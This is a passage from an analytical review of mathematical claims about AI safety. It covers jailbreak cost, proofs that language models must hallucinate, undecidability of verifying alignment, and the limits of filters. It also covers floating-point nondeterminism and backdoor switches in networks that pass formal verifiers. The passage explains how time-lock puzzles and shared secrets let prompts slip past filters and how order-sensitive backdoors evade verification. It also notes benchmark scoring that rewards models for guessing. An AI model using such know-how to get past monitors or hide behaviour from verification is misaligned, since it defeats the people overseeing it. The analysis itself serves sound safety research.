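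The reply is that security has always meant making attacks harder. Banks buy vaults even though anyone with enough time and tools can open one. FAR.AI accepts that every frontier model can be broken with enough resources and asks whether the amount required is high enough. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models give governments and companies time to prepare, which it calls an "adaptation buffer", before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available.

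How much a high price helps depends on the kind of harm. A universal jailbreak is reusable, so seven hours of work spread over 1,000 harmful requests comes to 25 seconds each, and other people can copy the jailbreak for free until the developer fixes the flaw. Developers can't fix copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Attackers can also choose which model to target, so for any harm that all four of FAR.AI's models could assist with, the relevant price is closer to $58 than to $14,000. Even $14,000 is a small sum if a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

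The argument that safety depends on how much effort an attack takes is therefore convincing for a well-defended service whose operator watches for attacks and repairs flaws quickly. Wolf and colleagues' stricter standard is closer to the right one for a model that anyone can download, or for a harm that needs only one success. The theorem doesn't prove that safeguards are pointless in either case, though it is commonly read that way, because a prompt can exist and still take any amount of effort to find.

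### What would escape the theorem

Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could act as a guardrail. A length limit gives a guarantee only if there is also a maximum on the evidence a permitted prompt can carry, and the theorem doesn't supply one. In the worked example, a limit of ten sentences seems to hold the bad author's weight at 0.015%, but $\beta$ is a minimum for the average evidence per sentence, and some ten-sentence prompts may carry far more. For Llama 2, the limit would have to be below three sentences, which would make the chatbot nearly useless.

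A second way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to change the system while it runs. The theorem assumes that the weights are fixed and that an attacker can influence the model only through the prompt. Wolf and colleagues recommend methods that adjust the model's internal vectors during generation. A separate classifier that checks the output also falls outside the theorem, because the model may be writing entirely as the bad author while the classifier blocks the text from reaching the user. Filters have limits too, but proving them requires a different argument.

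Removing the capability works differently, since the theorem may still hold afterwards. If a model has never learned how to make a certain weapon, a prompt may still get it to agree to help, and a scoring function would rate the answer as bad, but the instructions would be wrong. AISI reports early evidence that leaving harmful sources out of the training data can prevent a model from learning dangerous skills while preserving harmless ones, though it is unclear how precisely this can be done. This would not prevent insults, manipulation or lies, which require no knowledge that a developer could leave out.

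## Do theorems show that language models must state falsehoods?

A language model can state falsehoods even when nobody is attacking it. Several proofs conclude that it must, and this conclusion has spread well beyond computer science. Suzuki and colleagues, for example, quote a 2025 news article saying that hallucinations "can't be stopped". The proofs define hallucination differently and make different assumptions about the model, but one assumption that matters in nearly all of them is that the model gives an answer instead of saying "I don't know".

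### A truth chosen to contradict the models

Xu and colleagues prove their theorem by diagonalization, a method that Georg Cantor used to show that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. They list all the models in some class as $h_0, h_1, h_2,\dots$, counting every stage of a model's training separately, and all possible questions as $s_0, s_1, s_2,\dots$. They then define the correct answers by

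$$f(s_i)=\Delta(h_i(s_i)),$$

where $\Delta$ is any rule that turns a string into a different string. Model $i$ therefore gets question $i$ wrong. If question 0 is "What is 3 + 8?" and model 0 answers "11", the construction makes "11" incorrect. To produce infinitely many errors, Xu and colleagues choose an answer to question $i$ that differs from the answers of all the models numbered 0 to $i$. Model 5 is then wrong on question 5 and on every later question.

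This proves that some truth function defeats all the models on the list, but not that the facts of our world form such a function. The order of the list also determines where the guaranteed errors begin. If we sort models and questions by length, a model with a trillion bits of weights comes after roughly $2^{10^{12}}$ others, so its guaranteed errors begin only with questions that are around a trillion bits long. A different order could make the errors begin earlier, but it would also define a different truth function.

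The 2025 paper *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* repeats the construction but draws a much stronger conclusion, that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". The proof doesn't support this, because infinitely many errors can have a negligible total probability, as Suzuki and colleagues showed.

The option to abstain also weakens the result. Xu and colleagues' definition allows one correct output per question, so "I don't know" normally counts as an error. But they acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and they limit their claim to models that eventually answer something outside their training data. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) explicitly requires an answer. In one of its examples, a user asks a model for a grammatical sentence that it cannot generate, and the paper counts silence or refusal as failure, though neither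 is a falsehood.

Xu and colleagues add that their theorem doesn't apply to a model with an outside source of knowledge. That exception holds only if the source is right about the facts in question. A chatbot with a fixed database is still a single computer program, so diagonalization can construct a ground truth that the combined system gets wrong.

Some tasks are too large for any model, even without an invented truth. Xu and colleagues give the example of listing every string of $n$ letters over a two-letter alphabet. When $n$ is 50, the list has about $10^{15}$ entries. No chatbot will finish the list, but a chatbot can truthfully decline the task, as it can with questions that no program can decide.

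### Facts without a pattern

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derives a bound on how often a model states falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala assume that the training documents contain no errors, come independently from one fixed distribution, and state at most one arbitrary fact each. An arbitrary fact is one that no rule can predict, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. The model writes without a prompt. It is calibrated if the statements it writes with probability $z$ also occur with probability $z$, on average, in the kind of text it learned from.

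New text will contain some facts that were absent from the training data. A calibrated model gives the same total probability to statements it has never seen. It cannot tell which of these are true, and the false ones far outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods. The Good–Turing estimate, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, puts the share of unseen facts close to the share of training statements that occur exactly once. With $n$ training documents, and if all unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true, Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with 99% probability:

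$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\; M-\text{miscalibration}-300\,\frac{F}{W}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}.$$

Here $M$ is the share of facts seen exactly once, $F$ is the number of true facts, and $W$ is the number of possible false ones. Each birthday has 364 false alternatives, so the third term alone subtracts 0.82 and the bound is useless. The bound works for facts with far more false alternatives, such as who ate what, where and why. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a more general form of the result also becomes uninformative once the training corpus is too large relative to the number of unseen statements.

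### From classification to generation

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, obtained a bound that does cover birthdays. They compare writing valid text with recognizing it. Suppose a classifier sees a mixture of half valid texts and half random errors from a set $E$, and has to tell them apart. Any language model can do this job if we count a text as valid when the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. If $V$ is the set of valid texts, then

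$$\text{generation error}\;\ge\;2\cdot\text{classification error}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta .$$

The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration, the difference between how often the model writes texts above the threshold and how often those texts occur in the training distribution.

The proof splits twice the classification error into two parts, the share of valid text below the threshold and the share of $E$ above it. The model gives each error above the threshold a probability of more than $1/|E|$, so the share of $E$ above it is at most the model's probability of writing one of those errors. The share of valid text below the threshold differs by at most $\delta$ from the model's probability of writing anything below it. Valid texts contribute at most $|V|/|E|$ to that probability, and errors contribute the rest. Adding these bounds gives the inequality.

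For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues replace the classification error with the share $s$ of training statements whose subject appears exactly once. With $N$ statements about birthdays, the error rate is, with 99% probability, at least

$$s-\frac{2}{364}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta .$$

Suppose the training data contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20% of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. If users ask about people in proportion to how often the training text mentions them, a perfectly calibrated model errs on at least 18.0% of birthday questions. The paper also describes a calibrated algorithm that errs on at most 20.1%, so the bound is nearly exact. With the same 20% but only a million statements, the guaranteed minimum error rate drops to 7.7%, and with 100,000 statements the theorem doesn't guarantee any errors.

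The errors come from questions about people who never appeared in the training data. The number of people who appeared once matters because it indicates how many never appeared. A model can memorize the birthdays of those who appeared once, so it need not make errors about them.

Now suppose the model knows the answers to 80% of the questions and replies "I don't know" to the rest, although the training text always gives a date. It makes no errors, but 20% of its answers take a form that never occurs in the training text, so $\delta$ is 0.2 and the lower bound falls below zero. The theorem therefore permits a model that never states a falsehood, as long as it is not calibrated.

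Pretraining works against this, because if $\delta$ isn't zero, scaling some probabilities up or down would reduce the training loss. A good optimizer therefore brings $\delta$ close to zero. Later training has a different objective. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had no training after pretraining. Kalai and Vempala likewise warn against taking their bound as proof that hallucinations are inevitable.

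The calibration bound also leaves many familiar errors unexplained. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, or to invent titles of books and articles, since real titles usually appear many times in the training data. The classification inequality covers more errors, because a model can also classify badly if its design suits the task poorly. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D.

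Like the calibration bound, Suzuki and colleagues' reassuring theorem depends on the probability of meeting something absent from the training data. That probability may shrink slowly as the data grows because, as Kalai and Vempala note, in many kinds of data a constant fraction of entities appears exactly once, however large the dataset. The theorem also assumes that questions keep coming from the same distribution. Suzuki and colleagues prove that no single amount of data is enough for every distribution.

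### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that deployed models still guess, even though developers can train them to abstain, because of how benchmarks are scored. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or "I don't know". Guessing a birthday at random therefore scores 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining scores nothing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for abstaining and the other gives only partial credit.

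They propose telling the model that a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model that is right with probability $q$ expects to score

$$q-(1-q)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $q$ exceeds $t$. With $t=0.9$, an error costs nine points, so answering pays only if the model is more than 90% sure.

The arithmetic is correct, but it only describes test scores. The proof doesn't establish that hallucinations persist because developers train models to do well on these tests. That claim is a hypothesis about the AI industry.

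### The auction inside the model

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) uses mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies the rules of auctions and similar games. It treats parts of the model, such as attention heads, as competitors trying to influence the answer. Ideally, each part would report its knowledge truthfully, every relevant part would contribute, and the combined answer would be the best that the available knowledge supports and no more confident than the parts justify. Karpowicz proves that no way of combining the parts meets all four conditions when they compete over a fact they all hold.

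In another version, the parts forecast the next token. Suppose two parts give the token that occurs probabilities of 90% and 10%. Their average forecast is 50%, with a logarithmic loss of 0.69, while their separate losses average 1.20. In Karpowicz's theorem, this gap counts as confidence that the parts did not supply. If both parts had given the token 50%, there would be no gap. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the resulting sentence is true.

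A third version adds up contributions inside a transformer and always finds a gap, but the gap's size depends on how the analyst divides the network into parts, which has no effect on the output. Karpowicz says that the obstruction disappears in the first two versions when the parts don't compete or disagree, and that the theorems don't prove any answer false. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about trade talks whose outcome the model doesn't know. The model can truthfully answer that the talks took place and that it doesn't know the result. Karpowicz objects that users may find this answer unsatisfying.

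| Argument | If the model may abstain | If the model may look things up |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonalization | No falsehood on questions it declines | Escapes only if the source is right about the actual facts |
| Calibration bound | The bound can fall to zero | Fewer facts are out of reach |
| Scoring argument | Abstaining still earns no points | Guessing still pays when a search finds nothing |
| Auction theorem | A truthful answer exists but may count as a poor one | Evidence can support an answer that is still false |

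### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, consists of difficult factual questions that models answer without web search. It defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully correct, so a model that answers few questions correctly but declines the rest gets a low rate. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. We can use the scores published in autumn 2026 to work out roughly how often two leading models were right and wrong.

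| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but Carbon abstained much more often and had the higher net score, 54 against 46. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. A model with more knowledge won't necessarily abstain more when it is unsure. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 scored better overall than Opus 4.8 on AA-Omniscience, but answered more often when unsure, which raised its hallucination rate by 14 percentage points to 50%.

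Models have nevertheless improved quickly. Artificial Analysis (2025) found in November that even the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones on the original version of the test. In spring 2026, the lowest hallucination rate it listed was 17%. That figure comes from a later version that dropped questions that had become too easy, so the comparison, if anything, understates the progress.

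Web search reduces hallucinations but doesn't eliminate them. In a test of 950 multi-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and coding, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in 60% of cases without search and 30% with it. For GPT-5.2 in thinking mode, the figures were 54% and 38%. Both models date from late 2025.

Rates from different tests aren't comparable, and some are hard to interpret even on their own. On OpenAI's internal hallucination test, GPT-6 Astra scored 4.2% and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed these figures to 2% and 9.4% around the launch and then changed them back. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that Astra's technical documentation doesn't give the number of test questions.

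Easy questions are a better test of whether errors have become negligible. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model on Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam scored 92.4% for getting easy questions right every time. Its errors could still be very rare, since a model that is right 99.9% of the time has only about a 90% chance of answering the same question correctly 100 times in a row. One error in a thousand may be negligible when a model is answering trivia questions, but not when it is checking drug doses.

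### Which theorem predicted this?

Diagonalization applies equally to Fable 5.1 and Carbon, so it cannot explain why one guesses so much more than the other. Karpowicz's theorems make no prediction about error rates. The calibration bound correctly implies that a model can avoid falsehoods by abstaining on facts it never learned, but it gives no error rate for these models, because they have all had further training and nobody outside the companies knows how many of the tested facts appeared only once in their training data.

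The scoring argument comes closest. It predicts that models will keep guessing as long as tests reward it, and Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first in June because of its accuracy, not a low hallucination rate. But the argument doesn't explain why Google's models abstain so much more than other developers' models, since all developers compete on many of the same benchmarks. A direct test would be to train two copies of one model, identically except that only one loses points for wrong answers, and compare how often each guesses on questions that weren't in the training.

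## What do undecidability and filtering proofs rule out?

The hallucination theorem of Xu and colleagues and the claim that nobody can verify AI alignment both use diagonalization. Alan Turing used it in 1936 to prove that no program can check, for every program, whether that program eventually stops. If such a checker existed, we could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

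### From halting to harm

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends Turing's result to nearly every question about what programs do. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it. The theorem covers "never produces a harmful output" but not "is under 1,000 lines long", which concerns the program's text.

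In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) apply this reasoning to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. They consider a program that runs an arbitrary computation and then harms people. The program causes harm exactly when the computation halts, so a perfect harm detector would also solve the halting problem. They conclude that containment is "in principle, impossible".

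Even a very short program can be hard to judge as safe or unsafe. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that checks each even number from 4 upwards and takes a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true.

Similar arguments keep appearing. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) proves that no fixed verifier can certify every system that complies with a policy. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) proposes teaching students to use Rice's theorem to judge claims about "aligned" AI.

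### One checker for every program

Rice's theorem is about a single checker that has to handle all programs, so it does not imply that any particular program is impossible to verify. For any one program, either a checker that always answers "safe" or one that always answers "unsafe" is correct, although we may not know which. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, derive undecidability from Rice's theorem but stress that the result concerns arbitrary models. They argue that developers should build systems from parts with proven properties.

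The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A computer with $m$ bits of memory has only $2^m$ possible states, so without new input a deterministic program must stop or return to an earlier state within $2^m$ steps. After that it does nothing new, so a checker with enough time can settle any question about the program's behaviour.

A language model with a finite context window is therefore decidable in principle, but checking every input is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 1,000 positions, there are about $10^{4{,}699}$ possible inputs. A machine testing a trillion inputs every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than $10^{30}$.

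The best reply to the finiteness argument is that AI agents can run code. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, consider an agent that asks a computer to run one program and requests a dangerous program once the first one finishes. Predicting whether this agent is safe means solving the halting problem for the first program, even though the language model is finite. Real computers have limited memory and running time, and Franco and Gershenson find that safety is decidable under such limits but PSPACE-complete. This means deciding safety is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and nobody knows an efficient method for all cases.

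Pérez-Acle shows that perfectly predicting a program's behaviour can take about as long as running it, even when programs are limited to $T$ steps. An adversary can write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, as long as the prediction arrives within the time limit. A checker that is always right must therefore take roughly $T$ steps on this program, so it might as well run the program in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and block the forbidden action if it occurs.

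Containment can be easier than verification because blocking an action requires no prediction. Containment works for harms that need a specific permission, such as permission to transfer money, but it works less well for harmful advice, which the software would first have to recognize.

Most programs are much easier to judge than the adversary's. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, a test of the first 8 steps missed 30.2%, and a test of 32 steps missed 0.2%. A test of 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length. Random programs are a poor model of an AI agent, and an attacker can delay a violation for as long as necessary. But the experiment shows that we can't infer from a worst-case proof how often a checker fails.

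### Accepting only what is easy to check

A gatekeeper can admit only the programs it can prove safe and reject the rest, as the eBPF verifier does for programs that extend an operating system's kernel. This way it doesn't have to classify every program, but it also rejects some safe ones. Pérez-Acle measured how often this happens with small finite models by admitting only those that didn't contain the forbidden action anywhere. This rule never admitted an unsafe model, but the share of safe models it admitted fell from 71.9% to 47.3% as the models grew from three states to five.

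Melo and colleagues suggest checking each output with a judge function and replacing any output that fails with an approved default. They also require the system to stop after a finite number of steps, so that there is always an output to check. The guarantee depends on the judge function defining harm correctly.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people can verify restricted programs, but they argue that a superintelligence needs an unrestricted programming language and the state of the world as its input. That is a claim about which systems will be useful, and Rice's theorem doesn't support it. Nobody can verify a current chatbot because of the number of inputs, the complexity of the network and the lack of an agreed definition of harm, not because of Rice's theorem.

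### The Alignment Trap

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, makes a much stronger claim, that safe and highly capable AI is impossible for five independent mathematical reasons. The paper makes four main assumptions:

- A capable system can implement any yes-or-no function on a large set of inputs.
- Safety means that no possible input leads to a catastrophe.
- A higher error rate never lowers the risk.
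- Society tolerates less error as AI becomes more capable, until the permitted error approaches zero.

Yao's computational argument constructs a system from a logical formula with $m$ true-or-false variables. The system acts safely on settings of the variables that make the formula true and unsafely on the rest, so it is perfectly safe only if every setting makes the formula true. Checking this is coNP-complete, and no known method is efficient in all cases. A single bad setting out of $2^m$ gives an error rate of $2^{-m}$, so the proof works only if the permitted error is smaller than that.

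This hard region shrinks as systems grow. At a tolerance of one error in a billion, the proof covers only formulas with at most 29 variables, and a computer can easily check all 537 million settings of 29 variables. This contradicts Yao's claim that such a tolerance falls within the hard region for any sufficiently complex system.

For larger systems, random testing can bound the error rate on inputs like those tested, as Cheng and colleagues do with their sampling method. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion tests without a failure. Yao objects that a capable system may seek out the worst cases or behave differently during tests. This is a serious reason to distrust random testing, but it doesn't depend on the complexity proof.

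Yao argues geometrically that the weights of safe networks occupy zero volume among all possible weights, because an arbitrarily small change in the weights can push a network from above the required safety margin to below it. But the proof also assumes that the margin changes continuously with the weights. So if a network needs a margin of 0.01 and has 0.02, every sufficiently small change leaves it above 0.01, and the safe networks around it fill a region with positive volume. A related theorem, that training never reaches the safe networks, takes as axioms that these networks form a very thin set and that training paths avoid such sets.

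Yao also tries to extend the results from zero error to any small permitted error. This step requires every system that meets a loose limit to meet some stricter one as well, but only systems that meet a strict limit are guaranteed to meet a looser one. On the interval from −1 to 1, the single point 0 has no length, yet the points within 0.01 of it make up 1% of the interval. In Yao's experiment, 0.372% of 50,000 random policies, or about 186, had a hazard probability below 1%. Training also searches for good policies instead of drawing them at random.

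Yao is right that natural data contains few examples of rare disasters. Observing a one-in-a-million event usually takes at least a million samples, although developers can also construct examples. The remaining arguments, such as the claim that gains in capability generally reduce safety, are only sketched informally. They therefore don't prove the impossibility for systems that are allowed a small error.

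### Are all useful networks catastrophic?

In a later paper, *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025), Yao argues that every useful neural network is full of "catastrophes", places where a small change in the input can change the output sharply. For networks made of straight pieces, Yao counts every place where two pieces meet as a catastrophe. Such a kink need not be harmful, or even involve a sharp change. The function $\max(0,x)$ has a kink at 0, but its output there never changes faster than its input. Safety can also require sharp changes, since a model should answer a harmless question and refuse a harmful one that differs by a single word.

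Yao's argument depends on inferring from universality that a useful network must share the instabilities of typical functions. This doesn't follow, because the existence of weights that produce an unstable function doesn't show that a network with other weights is unstable.

Yao also cites a theorem by Hassler Whitney as showing that almost every smooth function has singularities throughout its domain. But for maps from one plane to another, the theorem shows that a typical map has only folds along curves and cusps at isolated points, so most of the plane has no singularities.

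The paper's numerical bound on the share of unstable inputs is

$$\rho\ge 1-e^{-\alpha C/\delta^{d-1}},$$

where $C$ is the number of neurons or parameters, $\delta$ is the size of the input change, $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $\alpha$ is a constant. In Yao's example, with two dimensions and $\delta=0.001$, the largest safe network has a size of about 0.00003, so even a single neuron fails. But a single neuron has one kink, along a straight line. In a disc of radius 1, the points within 0.001 of that line cover at most 0.13% of the area, whereas the formula gives practically 100%. The formula is meant for very large networks, so it can't set a limit far below one neuron.

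Yao's best evidence is that researchers have found adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that cause large errors, in many kinds of network. This shows that instability is common but doesn't prove that it is unavoidable. Yao also concedes that a random input is unlikely to trigger a failure, which is compatible with a small permitted error.

### When the filter is weaker than the model

The case against filters has stronger mathematical support. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied filters that read each prompt before it reaches an untrusted model and must let harmless prompts through. They proved, under a cryptographic assumption, that for some models no filter that runs much faster than the model can separate all harmful prompts from harmless ones.

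The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which hide a message so that anyone can recover it, but only after a set amount of computation. Using many computers in parallel doesn't speed this up. If the puzzles are secure and opening one takes a second, no filter limited to a hundredth of a second can distinguish the hidden message from random data. The model has enough time to open the puzzle.

Ball and colleagues designed the model in the proof to look for such puzzles and act on them, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. The theorem therefore shows that no fast filter protects every possible model, but not that a particular chatbot has this weakness. They argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real attacks. Their example is a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that seemed a theoretical edge case until someone used it in 2016 to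 steal over $60 million.

This proof no longer works if the filter can use as much computation as the model, because the filter can then solve the puzzle too. Ball and colleagues object that a filter as powerful as the model would also need aligning, and that developers might as well use it in place of the untrusted model. That objection is reasonable for a filter with the same general ability as the model, but the theorem limits the filter's computing time, and a filter could have plenty of time for one narrow task and still be unable to replace the model.

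Ball and colleagues also prove results about stronger filters, but under different conditions. Some prompts can get past every efficient filter if the model cooperates with the attacker, for instance through a shared secret. Another theorem covers filters that read the model's answers, even filters with more computing power than the model. Its proof constructs both a model and a measure of harm that neither the model nor the filter can consult. They note that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognize in the answer.

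Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters cannot achieve safety. This follows if safety means blocking every harmful prompt for every possible model. Filters can still be useful without meeting that standard, and the measured effort required for jailbreaks suggests that filters stop many attacks.

### Does harm level off above zero?

Preference training leaves harmful outputs possible, so a filter has to catch them. In July 2026, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay tested whether more filtering would eventually remove all harm (*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*). They used cybersecurity prompts and unsafe prompts from a public dataset. Their simplest filter draws several answers from the model and returns the one with the lowest risk score.

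| Model | Harmful with 1 query | With 16 queries | With 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super (70B) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120B) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

Two other kinds of filter gave similar results. In Dutt and colleagues' table, the rate was still falling at the last step for every model and filter, although they describe the pattern as a "harm floor" because the rate fell quickly at first and then levelled off above zero. For the largest model, the first sixteenfold increase in queries halved the rate. At the same pace, the next fourfold increase would have reduced it from 12% to 8.5%, and it actually fell to 9%. The smallest model's rate levelled off more clearly, at 26% compared with a projected 23%.

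The larger problem is that Dutt and colleagues used keywords both to choose answers and to judge them. If every answer from the largest model had the same 24% chance of a harmful label, and the filter's score always agreed with the label, a filter choosing from 16 answers would fail about once in eight billion cases. It failed in 12% of cases, so either some prompts produce answers that nearly always get the harmful label, or the score and the label often disagree.

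If some prompts nearly always produce the label, the model may be complying every time. Or any useful answer about network security may contain the listed words, even one that explains how to defend against an attack. Keywords can also miss harmful answers, so the true rate could be higher or lower. Dutt and colleagues acknowledge that they used no human evaluation and that their figures are not definitive lower bounds.

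Their theory doesn't predict a permanent minimum level of harm either. For one class of filters, the guaranteed minimum is proportional to $d/m$, where $d$ measures the complexity of the harmful category and $m$ is the number of queries, so it approaches zero as $m$ grows. Their main proposition gives a positive minimum for any fixed number of queries, but it doesn't require the filter to be useful. A filter that replaces every answer with a fixed refusal needs no queries and never returns anything harmful. Ball and colleagues exclude such filters by requiring that harmless prompts get through.

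The experiment is therefore good evidence that these filters left many answers labelled harmful after 64 queries, but weak evidence of a real floor. A better test would use far more than 64 queries, include harmless prompts to measure how much useful output each filter blocks, and have people judge the answers that get through. If the rate of human-confirmed harm stopped falling while a filter still let most harmless answers through, that would be evidence of a real floor for that filter.

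## Does a proof about real numbers hold on the hardware that runs the model?

Proofs about checkers and filters treat a model as one fixed function from prompts to answers. On real hardware, the answers also depend on how the chips round numbers, and many developers deploy lower-precision weights than the ones they tested.

### Why the order of additions matters

Computers do most neural network arithmetic in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. The 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so near $10^8$ the available numbers are 8 apart. Adding 1 to $10^8$ therefore gives $10^8$ again, and

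$$(10^8+1)-10^8=0,\qquad (10^8-10^8)+1=1 .$$

Floating-point addition is not associative, so regrouping the terms can change the sum. The bfloat16 format keeps only 8 significant binary digits, so a single rounding can change a number by up to 0.4%.

Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of many terms, often thousands. Graphics chips (GPUs) split such sums into parts, compute the parts in parallel and then combine them. *LLM-42* (2026) explains how this makes a model's output depend on other people's requests. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the batch size changes with demand. The way the GPU software splits each sum depends on the batch size, so the same prompt can pick up different rounding errors at different times. A different type or number of chips, or a new software version, can also change the order in which the terms are added.

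These errors build up from layer to layer, and they matter most when two candidates for the next token are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an example in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under one set-up, but under another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once two runs have chosen different words, they continue from different texts. The same prompt can therefore produce different text when it is run alone than when it is run in a batch, even under greedy decoding, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out.

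### How much the answers vary

Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters under 12 set-ups, one for every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. All runs used greedy decoding. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering. "Spread" is the standard deviation across the set-ups.

| | bfloat16 | float16 | 32-bit |
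|---|---|---|---|
| Spread in accuracy, 30 competition problems | 9.2 points | 5.7 points | 0 |
| Spread in accuracy, 500 mathematics problems | 1.0 points | 1.1 points | 0.1 points |
| Spread in answer length, competition problems | 9,190 tokens | 5,990 tokens | 0 |

On the 500 problems, the text differed between set-ups for over 90% of problems in bfloat16 and for 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic. The average score on a large test is thus fairly stable even when the text of nearly every answer changes. The spread of 9.2 points amounts to fewer than three of the 30 competition problems. Models that answer without long reasoning varied less. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the spread in answer length on the competition problems was 211 tokens.

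Using 32-bit numbers throughout roughly doubles memory and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits for each calculation, which used 34% less memory than full 32-bit inference and kept the share of diverging answers below 3.4%. Higher precision makes rounding errors small enough that they rarely change which token is chosen, although addition is still not associative.

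A model can give the same output every time if its set-up doesn't change. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, generated 100 replies from each of two chat models, then repeated the run with the same weights and software, and every reply matched its counterpart from the first run. A developer who tests a model under one set-up can therefore get the same refusals every time while users on another set-up see something different. Yuan and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, so their figures don't show how often a change of batch alone turns a refusal into compliance.

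### Networks that pass verification and fail in use

The hidden switches that Szász and colleagues planted in networks rely on the same effect as the sum above. Each switch is a detector neuron that adds up constants. The network works normally if the neuron gets one total and gives wrong answers if it gets another, even on ordinary inputs.

They built five such networks from a small one that recognizes handwritten digits. Its accuracy was 98.11% with the switch off and 0.11% with it on. For one network, running on a GPU with the software library PyTorch, changing the batch size from 1 to 10 images raised accuracy from 0.11% to 98.11%.

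They then ran eight verifiers, programs that try to prove that small changes to an input don't change its label. The tools were MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. They tested the order-sensitive switches at three levels of difficulty in eight environments.

| What the switch responds to | Environments that set it off | Verifiers that found it |
|---|---|---|
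| Precision | The precision its designer chose | 0 of 8 |
| Order of additions, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Order of additions, harder | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Order of additions, hardest | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The verifiers failed because they account for rounding in only one order of addition. They compute an interval for each neuron's value and round its ends outwards, which guarantees that the interval contains the real-number result. But if the network adds the terms in a different order, rounding can put its result outside the interval. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on the harder switch to luck, since these tools happened to use wider intervals or a different order. Verifying in exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed network would still round.

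A guarantee is possible if the hardware always adds in one known order and the verifier follows that order at the same precision. If the order can vary, the verifier needs to find the orders that give the smallest and largest sums. Szász and colleagues suspect this problem is NP-hard, which would mean no efficient method is likely to work in all cases.

### Certificates that allow for rounding

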